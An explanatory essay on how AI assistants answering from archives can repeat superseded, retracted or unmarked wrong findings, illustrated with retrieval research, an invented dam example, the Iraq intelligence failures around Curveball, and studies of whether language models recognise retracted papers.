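# How AI assistants should treat superseded, retracted or wrong findings in institutional archives

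## Superseded, retracted and wrong findings in an archive

Organisations keep reports, assessments, policies and correspondence for decades, and some of these become outdated or turn out to be wrong. A new study replaces an old estimate, an agency withdraws a guideline, or somebody notices that a calculation used the wrong inputs. The old document generally stays in the archive with its text unchanged. Staff who were there for the correction may remember to ignore the old document, but an AI assistant searching the archive for a newcomer has only the passages its search returns.

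The resulting failure is easy to miss. A user asks a factual question, and the search turns up an assessment from some years ago. Nothing in it shows that its conclusion has been overturned, so the assistant repeats the conclusion with an accurate citation. The correction may well be in a separate file in the same archive. The error is in a finding, which is a claim that a document presents as established. A finding is distinct from the document that contains it, since a report can contain forty sound findings and one wrong one.

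### How an assistant answers from an archive

A language model's training data seldom includes an organisation's internal files. Builders therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection and adds the documents it finds to the model's input, so that the model can answer from them. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), RAG suits large and mostly unstructured collections built up over years, such as manuals, project reports or case records. Institutional archives generally fit this description.

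Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text from each file and cuts it into short pieces called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, and a database stores the results. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system with typical sizes, which cuts PDFs into chunks of at most 1,000 characters. When a question arrives, the system fetches the 20 chunks closest to it and reorders them with another model. The language model that writes the answer receives only the top five, perhaps 800 words of the archive.

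In newer assistants, the language model runs the search itself and can search again if the first results seem inadequate. This helps with a superseded, retracted or wrong finding only if something prompts the model to look for a correction, and an old report that states its findings confidently is unlikely to do that.

"Closest" has an exact meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $\mathbf{A}$ and the chunk's vector $\mathbf{B}$:

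$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{A}\cdot\mathbf{B}}{\|\mathbf{A}\|\,\|\mathbf{B}\|}$$

The formula has no term for a document's date or for whether it still applies. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives an example from a construction project, in which an engineer asks what grade of concrete to use for a permanent station box. The answer is Grade 40, though retaining walls not attached to the box may stay at Grade 30. Finding this answer requires following deletions and replacements through documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024. A standard search returns passages from all three because they all match the question, with no sign that the last one overrides the others. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when an organisation makes a small amendment to a policy, such as changing "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to the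 question.

The opposite problem arises when the correcting document looks nothing like the one it corrects. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of a security engineer who asks whether a flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The original disclosure matches the question almost word for word and states that no fix exists. Two months later the maintainers published a release note with the fix, but its text refers to a "release" and a version number. The note ranked 420th by similarity in a collection of 2,300 documents, so a system that gives the model only the top five results will never include it.

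Bacellar also defines what a search should return in such cases. Ordinary search finds a set $S$ of documents. The closure, $\mathrm{cl}(S)$, adds every document that supersedes a member of $S$. The frontier, $\mathrm{front}(\cdot)$, then keeps only the documents that nothing else in the set supersedes. The result should be $\mathrm{front}(\mathrm{cl}(S))$. Ranking by relevance can't compute this, because the computation requires information about which document supersedes which. The passages often lack that information. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, encountered this problem with about 73,000 Chinese government documents. A document in force could have nearly the same wording as a repealed one, and many documents shared a generic title beginning "Notice on".

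### Faithful to the source and still wrong

Developers commonly check a RAG system for faithfulness, which is agreement between the answer and the documents behind it. Correctness is agreement between the answer and the facts. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge the two separately for each sentence. One of their four categories, "faithful but incorrect", covers sentences that match a source that is inaccurate or out of date. A sentence can also fall into this category when the source contains no error. In their example, the question is when George Orwell wrote *1984*, and the answer is 1949, which the document gives as the year of publication. Ma and colleagues date the writing to 1948.

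A high faithfulness score gives little protection against superseded, retracted or wrong findings. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for instance, counts a claim as supported when a judging model finds it at least 50% probable that the cited source entails it. This measure checks claims only against the sources the system cited, so a system can score well while citing the wrong ones. A careful user who opens the citation has the same problem, because the old report does contain the claim. Wang and colleagues, whose system serves staff at public-service counters, regard "a well-formed wrong answer wearing a seemingly real citation" as more dangerous than no answer.

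Whether an answer citing a superseded document is correct can depend only on the date in the question. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) built a test on this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They wrote answers citing internet technical standards that had since been replaced. These answers were wrong when the question asked about a date after the replacement. The researchers then changed the date to one before the replacement, which made the same answers correct. An assistant that simply distrusted old documents would get the second case wrong.

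### Four conditions of an old finding

A finding is superseded when a later finding or rule replaces it, though it may have been right when it was written. *Guidelines to Federal Organizations on Security Assurance and Acquisition/Use of Tested/Evaluated Products* (Roback, 2000) advised US agencies on buying security products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the guide, withdrew it in August 2018 because it pre-dated many relevant laws and no longer reflected the institute's programmes. NIST did not give an error as a reason. The guide is still the right source for what NIST recommended in 2005, but not for advice on buying a product now.

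The guide also shows how a correction can become separated from the text it concerns. NIST put its status notice (any record that someone has corrected, replaced, disputed or withdrawn another record) on a cover sheet. The pages behind it are unchanged, and their advice to agencies is still in the present tense. Once software has split the file into chunks, a search can easily return the advice without the cover sheet.

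A retracted finding is one that its publisher or issuer has formally withdrawn; intelligence agencies also use the words recalled and rescinded. Many retracted findings can be treated as false, but not all. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, lists fabricated data and unreliable results as grounds for retraction, but also duplicate publication and copyright infringement, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*. If a journal retracts the second copy of a paper that was published twice, the measurements are still as good as they were before. Publishers also retract papers in large batches when they uncover organised manipulation, and these batches can include work by authors who had no part in it. COPE now recommends offering those authors a fresh review, according to Retraction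 Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A retraction removes the publisher's backing for a claim, and sometimes all of the evidence for it, but it is rarely evidence that the opposite is true. An assistant should therefore stop basing conclusions on a retracted finding, and it needs to know the reason for the retraction before it can tell the user anything stronger than that the finding was withdrawn.

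Unmarked errors are wrong findings that no notice in the archive identifies as wrong. In many cases nobody has spotted the mistake, but in others somebody has and the record remains unchanged. Under *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), an editor may reasonably decide against correcting a paper more than about ten years old, partly because the authors or the data may no longer be available. A miscalculated dose in a 2009 paper could therefore stay in the literature unflagged. Shah and colleagues note that registers of replacements are seldom complete, and that a missing entry in effect makes the old document appear current. An assistant can look for a notice of the other conditions, but to find an unmarked error it has to compare the finding with other evidence, and I expect it to miss many cases.

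A disputed finding is one that someone contests and nobody has settled. *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), a US health-privacy rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out a procedure for such disputes. If a hospital refuses a patient's request to amend a record because it considers the record accurate and complete, the patient may file a statement of disagreement and the hospital may write a rebuttal. The hospital must attach or link these papers to the disputed record and include them, or an accurate summary, whenever it later discloses that record. Journals have a looser equivalent, the expression of concern, which they use when doubts about a paper are credible but the evidence is still inconclusive. An assistant should report that the parties disagree rather than pick the newer or more official side.

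The label on a notice does not always match the finding's actual status, so the stated reason is usually a better guide. NIST labels its old guide "withdrawn", which sounds like a retraction, but the reasons it gives are those for superseding a document. ICMJE distinguishes errors that authors should have recognised at the time from debate and evolving science, which it does not count as errors.

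### Why organisations keep bad records

Deleting bad records would solve part of the problem and is sometimes right. UK data-protection law requires organisations to take reasonable steps to erase or rectify inaccurate personal data without delay. But the ICO, the regulator that oversees this law, says organisations may keep records of mistakes if the records do not mislead anyone about the facts. A misdiagnosis can stay in a patient's file after doctors have corrected it, because it explains the treatment the patient received. If an employment tribunal rules that a dismissal was unfair, the employer should add the ruling to the record but need not delete every mention of the alleged misconduct, because the dismissal still happened.

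Accountability is another reason to preserve wrong findings. US federal agencies must keep records of their decisions and essential transactions, in enough detail to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and the people its actions directly affect. The statute, reproduced in the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies (44 U.S.C. Chapter 31)*, lets agencies dispose of records of temporary value. But agency heads must report unlawful alteration of records as well as unlawful destruction, so quietly rewriting an old assessment is also risky. A court or an inquiry will want to know what information officials had when they made a decision, including the parts that were wrong.

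When the US health department drafted its rule on amending medical records, commenters said that later doctors and litigants might need the original entries. The department agreed and removed the word "correction" from the provision to make clear that the rule did not require anyone to delete anything (Bricker Graydon, *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*). A hospital that accepts an amendment must identify the affected records and append or link the new information. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform others who hold the old information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. ICMJE asks journals to archive every earlier version of a corrected article, with a prominent note that a newer one exists.

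A less drastic option is to keep the record in the archive but hide it from searches. Wang and colleagues do a version of this, filtering documents by status and scope before ranking them. They accept the risk that if the software gets a document's dates or successor wrong, the filter can remove the document that contains the answer. A cruder filter that dropped everything superseded would also remove the right answers to questions about the past. No status filter can catch an error that hasn't been marked.

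### The spillway example

The following case is invented. A dam's owner has four documents in its archive:

- Report A (2019), in which engineers conclude that the dam's spillway can pass a 1-in-1,000-year flood.
- Review B (2021), in which reviewers find that the authors of A used the wrong flow data, and lower the figure to a 1-in-200-year flood.
- Emergency plan C (2022), whose authors cite A.
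- Briefing D (2024), whose author cites C.

In 2026 a user asks the owner's AI assistant what flood the spillway can pass.

The gap between the two figures is large. A 1-in-1,000-year flood has a 0.1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year, and a 1-in-200-year flood has a 0.5% chance. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood of that size or larger within 50 years is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, about 5%, for the first and $1 - 0.995^{50}$, about 22%, for the second.

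Report A was an unmarked error from 2019 until the reviewers finished B. The archive now holds a correction, but only as a separate file, and nobody has put a notice on A. A would be retracted if its owner had formally withdrawn it, disputed if the engineers behind it stood by their flow data, and superseded if the data had been right in 2019 and the river had changed since.

On the evidence in the archive, the answer to the user's question is 1-in-200. If the user instead asks what capacity the emergency planners assumed in 2022, the answer is 1-in-1,000, and the assistant needs A and C to give it.

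A similarity search could well return A, C and D but miss B, particularly if B is mostly about river gauges and hardly mentions the spillway. The model would then have three documents that agree. Favouring recent documents, a common remedy, makes things worse in this case. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies outdated information using a mock search engine that, like real ones, discounts documents as they age. For the dam, this discount would favour C and D, which both give the figure that no longer holds, over B.

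Even Bacellar's target can leave wrong findings in the results. If the search finds A, C and D, the closure adds B, because B supersedes A, and the frontier then drops A. C and D remain because, under Bacellar's definition, only a later document can supersede an earlier one, and B is older than both. The assistant would end up with the correct figure from B and the wrong one from C and D, neither of which is marked as depending on a report that the reviewers had already overturned.

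## How intelligence agencies kept using a source they had disowned

In the spillway example, the archive holds a correction, but nobody has attached it to the report it corrects. US intelligence agencies had this problem in 2002 when they were assessing whether Iraq had biological weapons. A presidential commission, known as the WMD Commission, later read the raw reports, the papers that relied on them and many of the internal emails about them. In the opening letter of its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the commissioners call the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. In the first chapter, *Case Study*, they trace individual claims from the people who made them to the documents that repeated them.

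A raw report records what a source told a collector. Analysts use raw reports, among other things, to write finished intelligence for policymakers. When collectors conclude that a source made things up, they can issue a fabrication notice, which warns readers about the source. They can also recall the source's reports, which withdraws them. In this case, the US Defense Department's collectors issued a notice in 2002 but did not recall any reports.

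### A notice that nobody attached

In February 2002, the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, told the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) about an Iraqi defector. The DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which collected intelligence from human sources, interviewed him and circulated one report in March. He claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile biological laboratories to evade UN inspectors. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the officer who interviewed him thought that he had embellished much of his account and that someone had coached him. The DIA report omitted the officer's doubts, called the defector "considered reliable" and noted that he had passed a polygraph test.

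The agencies found him out within weeks, and then went back to using him:

- In April 2002 the CIA published an assessment saying that Defense HUMINT had dropped him after four meetings, on suspicion that he was a fabricator.
- In May the DIA issued a fabrication notice, calling his information unreliable and in some instances "pure fabrication".
- In July a senior intelligence officer passed the concerns on to the State Department. On 13 July, policymakers received a paper attributing Iraq's mobile production facilities to "defectors", and he was one of the three behind it.
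- In October his claim appeared in the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment.
- On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, cited him to the UN Security Council as an Iraqi major who had defected.

The Commission blamed a missing procedure. Defense HUMINT had no rule requiring it to reissue a source's earlier reports with a warning or recall after a fabrication notice. The notice went out as a separate message, and the March report stayed unmarked in analysts' databases. An analyst who opened the report had to remember that the notice existed and recognise that the report came from the same man, which the text of a raw report did not always make obvious. The commissioners thought somebody would probably have caught the error before Powell's speech if Defense HUMINT had reissued the report with a recall notice.

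Even people who knew about the notice failed to connect it to the claim. A Defense HUMINT division chief attended two meetings, on 2 and 3 February, where officials checked the intelligence in Powell's draft. He knew that the INC source was a fabricator but did not realise that the passage about mobile laboratories came from that source. He had also helped clear the source's report for declassification without noticing whose it was.

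One official, a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA, did make the connection when he read the draft speech. On 4 February, the day before Powell spoke, he emailed the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force and identified the major as "the Vanity Fair source - who was deemed a fabricator". The deputy chief told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he took this for hyperbole. He assumed that if a real fabrication notice existed, the CIA's weapons analysts must already know about it, so he did nothing further. He could have settled the matter by looking up the notice, but nothing in the report prompted him to.

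*Vanity Fair* had quoted the defector, without naming him, in May 2002. The annotated copy of the October estimate cites that article, not the DIA's report, as the source of his claim. Even a proper recall of the March report would not have affected the article the drafters cited, unless somebody knew that the magazine's defector and the DIA's were the same man. An institutional archive can easily have this problem, because press cuttings, slides and emails repeat a finding without a reference to the report it came from.

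This source did not mislead the United States about Iraq on his own, and most of the damage came from another source, whom the agencies had not yet disowned. In its post-war review, the CIA judged that he and another INC source had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments. His single report concerned research laboratories and did not mention mobile production. He matters here because the agencies had already done the hard part, discovering that he was lying, and still kept using his reporting.

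### A hundred reports from one man

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built several mobile units for making biological weapons and that one of them had started production in 1997. The Germans passed summaries to Defense HUMINT, which circulated 95 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA circulated a handful more. Official counts differ, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence received 112 reports from his debriefings. He spoke in English and Arabic, interpreters translated his words into German, and American officers translated the German into English.

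The Germans did not let US intelligence officers question the source about his claims until March 2004, and Defense HUMINT made no attempt to check him by other means. Its officials told the commissioners that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts were responsible for validating him. Analysts could judge whether a story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether the source had been where he claimed.

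In the October 2002 estimate, the drafters attributed their judgment on mobile facilities to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject, two other sources had supplied one each, and the remaining support came from the INC source. The drafters also called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his designs would work, but a policymaker would naturally take the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

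The Commission found that readers of most CIA reports could not tell whether a series came from one source repeating himself or from several sources who agreed. Foreign agencies that shared reports without identifying the source added to the risk of circular reporting, in which a repeat of one person's claim looks like confirmation from someone else.

The wording hardened as the agencies reused his material:

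| Date | Wording in the assessment |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production (testimony to Congress by George Tenet, the director of central intelligence) |
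| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons (the National Intelligence Estimate) |

New reports from Curveball were still arriving between the first two assessments, but Defense HUMINT circulated none after September 2001, so the firmer wording of autumn 2002 owed little to new reporting from him. The oldest of the four documents included the phrase "a single source". An assistant that favoured the newest document would go wrong here, as it would with the dam, because that document was the most confident and the furthest from the evidence.

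### Doubts that softened on the way up

People inside the CIA had long doubted Curveball. The Defense Department officer who later wrote the *Vanity Fair* email had met him in May 2000 for a medical test and came away worried that he had a drinking problem. In April 2002 a second foreign service, which also received his reporting, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of people it would normally assess as fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he said.

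The clearest warning came in the autumn of 2002, when Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, asked a German intelligence representative over lunch for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the representative called Curveball crazy and said he might be a fabricator. Drumheller passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agency had plenty of other evidence.

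In December an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to decide how far to trust Curveball. A senior officer from Drumheller's division argued that nobody had vetted him and that the agency should not rely on him. An analyst from WINPAC, the CIA's weapons-analysis centre, argued just as strongly that his reporting was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The aide then wrote a summary, which began with the conclusion that US intelligence had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review" and listed five reasons. The aide left out the officer's argument that the agency should not rely on him, but acknowledged further down that questions remained about his truthfulness. In a question-and-answer section near the end, the aide added that the Germans "may now be downgrading" their own view of him.

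Summaries often lose caveats this way, and a language model condensing that memorandum could easily drop the ones that remain. The commissioners concluded that criticism of Curveball "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it moved up the chain of command. They found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed the doubts on to Powell.

Who heard what is still disputed. Drumheller said he warned McLaughlin in person before the speech and mentioned the problem to Tenet by phone the night before it. McLaughlin and Tenet both denied this. In *The Record on Curveball*, Prados (2007) compares the accounts and finds the denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. He also records Tenet's counterclaim that the German representative, when asked years later, denied having called Curveball a fabricator.

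Better circulation of the doubts might not have changed the estimate. WINPAC's analysts received many of the warnings and kept their confidence in Curveball. By 2001 they also knew that satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile units supposedly used to leave one site, but they decided it might be a temporary structure meant to deceive American satellites. The Commission thought the basic cause of the error was a strong prior belief that Iraq had such weapons, which made one unvetted source seem sufficient. A status notice can't do much about such a belief, although it does give a sceptical reader evidence to cite.

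### From "all false" to a recall

After the invasion, US analysts went to Iraq to check Curveball's story. The people he had named as colleagues in the mobile weapons programme knew nothing about it. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the programme began. He had described a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but his family said he was abroad at the time. By the end of October 2003, the analysts had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group, which was leading the search for weapons, that his reporting was "all false".

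The CIA recalled it in May 2004, about seven months later. In between, officials obtained travel records that confirmed the family's account, and most analysts gave up on him in January. Tenet received a briefing on the findings in February. In March the Germans finally let CIA officers interview Curveball, who could not explain the wall, by then known to be solid and six feet high. A declassified CIA memorandum, *Results of Direct CIA Contact with BND Source "Curveball"*, records the officers' conclusion that he had fabricated his access to a mobile weapons project. (The BND is the German foreign intelligence service.)

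The CIA's Inspector General gave three main reasons for the delay. Senior managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work before they corrected anything, the agency was still trying to get direct access to Curveball, and WINPAC's managers were struggling to reconcile sharp disagreements among their own analysts. Managers also feared embarrassment if they disavowed him and his story then proved true. WINPAC analysts told investigators that another motive was concern over how a reversal would look to the agency's leadership and to officials in Washington.

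The Inspector General's three reasons are fairly good reasons for not yet calling Curveball a fabricator, but much weaker ones for leaving his reports unmarked. The agency could have labelled the reports as disputed in October 2003, with a line on what investigators had found so far, and replaced the label once the question was settled.

The recall was also incomplete. In October 2003, a second source on mobile facilities flatly contradicted his earlier statement, yet Defense HUMINT never recalled or corrected the original report. As of March 2005, the DIA also had not recalled the reporting of another defector who the CIA believed was acting under the INC's direction. The German service still officially stood by Curveball.

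The CIA took more care with three reports about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, which drew on forged documents. CIA officials told the commissioners that they recalled two of the reports. Because the third included information that was not in the forgeries, they reissued it with a warning that its contents might be fabricated.

### Judgments built on judgments

Withdrawing a raw report does not correct the finished papers based on it. In 2005 the Commission found that US agencies still had no electronic system for tracking the sources behind finished papers and briefings, so there was "no way to know which pieces relied upon what information". The CIA's memorandum on Curveball describes one judgment that someone correcting the record would need to find. Analysts had concluded that two trailers found in Iraq in 2003 were probably for making biological weapons, largely because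 they resembled the plants he had described. After his account was discredited, CIA analysts became uncertain about the trailers, and the DIA concluded that they were probably for a chemical process such as making hydrogen.

The link is harder to find when one assessment rests on another. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls this layering, which it defines as building an assessment mainly from previous judgments, without substantial new reporting. The committee accepts that analysts often have to do this, but it objects to new assessments that leave out the accumulated uncertainty of the old ones.

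The committee's main example is the agencies' judgment, in the October 2002 estimate, that Iraq had resumed chemical weapons production and held as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. That judgment rested largely on an earlier one, that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002. The earlier judgment rested on the view that a type of tanker truck seen in satellite images was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Readers of the estimate could not see that its judgment about production and stockpiles depended on this interpretation of the truck.

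Some invented numbers show how much can disappear in such a chain. Suppose that the truck has a 70% chance of indicating weapons activity. If it does, there is a 70% chance that Iraq was moving weapons, and if it was moving them, a 70% chance that its stockpile was growing. The probability that all three hold is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34.$$

An analyst who treats each earlier step as settled will report 70%, about twice what the chain supports. The stockpile could still have been growing for some other reason, but the truck would be poor evidence of that.

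Layering also occurred across subjects. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commissioners that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, but Curveball's reports on biological weapons pushed them back towards believing that it did. They reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones. A search for papers that cited Curveball could therefore miss a chemical weapons assessment that his claims had made more confident.

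### Britain withdrew its reports, but few people heard

Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had a similar problem with two reports it issued in September 2002, while the government was preparing its public dossier on Iraqi weapons. They came from a "new source on trial". The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, says this source gave the dossier's drafters significant assurance. The Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) says SIS withdrew both reports in July 2003 because the chain of people behind them had lost all credibility. After the war, SIS had interviewed the man who supposedly supplied the information, and he denied doing so.

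So SIS withdrew the reports themselves, which Defense HUMINT had failed to do. But Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, said he learned of the withdrawal only that September, when SIS asked him to agree to show the reports to a parliamentary committee. The committee's published report did not mention the withdrawal. Tony Blair, the prime minister, told Parliament he thought he had learned of the doubts during Butler's inquiry, in 2004.

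Secrecy had also caused trouble earlier. The later Iraq Inquiry recounts that SIS circulated one of the reports so narrowly that experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff could not see it. Those experts might have questioned it before the dossier came out. An AI assistant that respects access permissions, as it should, could reproduce this problem. If a user may read a paper but not the restricted notice that withdraws one of its sources, the assistant will find only the paper. A possible remedy is to share the fact of a withdrawal more widely than the reasons for it.

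Butler's committee also questioned the reporting behind the government's claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, and found that a foreign service's reports on biological agents were seriously flawed. In October 2004, two years after the dossier, the Foreign Office minister Symons (2004) told Parliament that SIS had formally withdrawn both lines of reporting, and called this normal practice.

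### What the agencies changed

Defense HUMINT began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the fabrication or recall notice electronically attached. The director of the CIA started work on common procedures for all the agencies, so that their computer systems would link an original report to any later notice, recall or correction. That work was unfinished when the commissioners wrote in March 2005, and they were unsure whether the agencies could overcome the technical obstacles.

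In September 2004 the CIA also began including fuller source descriptions in its raw reports. The commissioners expected these to help analysts tell corroborating reports from repeated ones. For National Intelligence Estimates, the agency that collected a report now had to review and verify the source's reliability. Under that rule, Defense HUMINT would have had to look up the INC source before the October 2002 estimate went out.

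The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later set general rules for finished papers in two directives, issued in 2007 and reissued in 2015. Under the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, analysts should describe what affects the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether it is still current. They should also state whether a major judgment is consistent with earlier published analysis or departs from it. Directive 206, on sourcing, requires endnotes that identify a paper's sources.

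The endnotes are most useful when a finding is withdrawn. If each paper lists its sources by a stable identifier, software can find every paper that cites a recalled report, which nobody could do in 2005. A single search finds only direct citations, so tracing layered judgments means repeating the search on each paper it finds. The software will still miss any influence that no author cited, such as Curveball's on the chemical weapons analysts.

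### Which failures software could fix

The unattached notice is the easiest problem to fix. A database can store a report's status in its record, and a search system can pass that status to the model with every passage it retrieves. Without such a link, an AI assistant would probably have done no better than the analysts of 2002, because a question about Iraq's mobile laboratories would tend to bring up the March report and miss the notice, as with the lodash release note.

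Software can partly solve the problem of the unrecognisable source. Agencies have good reason to hide identities, but a system could give each source a permanent hidden code and use it to apply warnings and count sources. It could then show readers that 100 reports come from one person without revealing who he is. Copies outside the system are harder to handle. A language model might well match an unnamed defector in a magazine to one in a DIA report, but the match would be a guess for somebody to check, and a wrong one would discredit a good source.

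An assistant can recover a lost caveat if someone wrote it down in a document the assistant can reach. It could compare the October 2002 estimate with the December 2000 paper and point out that "a single source suggests" had become "has". It would also need to check whether new evidence justified the stronger wording. But many of the caveats about Curveball were in operational messages that analysts outside the CIA never saw, so comparing finished papers would not have recovered them.

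Software can do little about the reluctance to retract. A system can list reports that have been under challenge for months and prompt their owners for a decision, but someone with the authority to recall them has to be willing to do it. Curveball's reports had no official mark against them from October 2003 until the recall in May 2004, so an assistant that relied on official status would have presented them as sound.

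## Whether AI systems notice that a paper has been retracted

Published science probably has better records of withdrawn findings than any other large archive. A journal that retracts a paper normally publishes a notice, and public databases list the retraction. In 2002, US analysts had no such list for identifying reports that came from a known fabricator. If AI systems miss retracted papers, they will probably do worse with an organisation's internal files, where the only record of a withdrawal may be an email.

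### From the journal to the search tool

The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US body that sets standards for publishers and libraries, has recommended how to announce a retraction. Under NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a publisher should:

- add "RETRACTED:" to the start of the paper's title, with the colon, so that nobody confuses a withdrawn paper with one about "Retracted Teeth"
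- put a watermark on the PDF, and a running header with the date of the retraction
- publish a separate notice that anyone can read for free, ideally with the reason, and link the notice and the paper to each other
- send the new status in machine-readable form to the databases and archives that received the original paper.

The recommendations are voluntary, and publishers' practices vary. Some have given a retraction notice the same identifier as the retracted paper, and some have deleted the paper's database record instead of updating it.

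Publishers register each paper's DOI, a permanent identifier, with Crossref, and can add a retraction to the same record. Crossref also distributes a database of retractions that staff at the news site Retraction Watch compile by hand. Research catalogues such as OpenAlex and Scopus mark papers as retracted, and an AI search tool can use those marks.

OpenAlex marks most older retracted papers as retracted. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from the Retraction Watch database, all retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex contained 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. Works published a year or more after the retraction still cited 212 of the 397. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, estimates that only about 5% of citations to retracted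 papers acknowledge the retraction.

The retraction notice can still be missing from the copies and extracts that AI systems use. Authors post their papers on preprint servers and personal websites, and the publisher may not know where. A PDF saved before the retraction has no watermark, and an organisation's archive may hold hundreds of these. Some tools don't read the whole paper. According to McGill University, the scientific search assistant Consensus writes its quick summaries from abstracts alone, so a warning elsewhere on the page won't reach the model.

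Splitting the text into chunks can also separate a paper's findings from the "RETRACTED:" in its title, just as it can separate the text of NIST's old guide from its cover sheet. NISO's running header would put the status on every page, but a page usually has several thousand characters, so most 1,000-character chunks would still lack the header even if the text-extraction software kept it.

Training data can also include retracted papers without any mention of the retraction. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific texts for training language models, and estimates that about 12,200 are in it. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. An AI model did the checking, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses, so an independent count would be useful. The result is still plausible,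 because a collection of papers will mostly contain the original texts.

An assistant can recall a retraction from its training, read a notice in the text it has received, or look up the paper's status in a database or on the web. Researchers have often tested these abilities together, which makes the results hard to interpret. A model that remembers few retractions could still be safe in a product that checks every paper. Reading notices perfectly does not help if the product never supplies them.

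### Recalling a retraction from training

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested recall indirectly. They collected 217 papers that had attracted much attention in the news and on social media. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. In September 2024 the researchers gave each paper's title and abstract to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which had no web access during the test. They asked it 30 times to rate each paper's quality on the four-point scale that UK universities use.

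None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem, and 73% of the papers had average scores between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading"). The model's training cutoff explains little of this, because only eight of the papers first attracted serious concerns after it.

The request was about quality, so the model may have had information about some retractions and left it out. Users who ask for a literature summary could miss retractions in the same way, since few people think to ask about them. The researchers also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of its answers were at least partly positive, and it endorsed 12 claims every time. One of the 12 was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of this species is a forgery and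 the journal retracted the paper in 2012. Most of the other claims are harder to judge, because a claim from a retracted paper can still be true. The model was more careful about COVID-19, the subject of three of the five claims it consistently doubted.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models, running offline, the titles and abstracts of 161 papers from the same set and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, early enough for the news to reach the training data. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B 19 (12%). All three recognised the same 14 papers. Independent guesses at those rates would have produced fewer than one such match on average, so the models had learned something about these papers, but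 the reasons they gave were often wrong.

This result may understate what the models know. The test was meant to measure memory, but the instructions told the models to answer from the title and abstract. They often treated it as a reading test, and explained in many of their wrong answers that nothing in the text indicated a retraction.

Thelwall also checked for false alarms, using 34,070 sound papers from eight journals. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 28 times and correctly called one sound about 48,800 times; many other answers were missing or in an unusable format. Some of the false alarms, in this test or a parallel one with full texts, included complete but invented retraction notices, one of which described plagiarism in detail and named the wrong journal.

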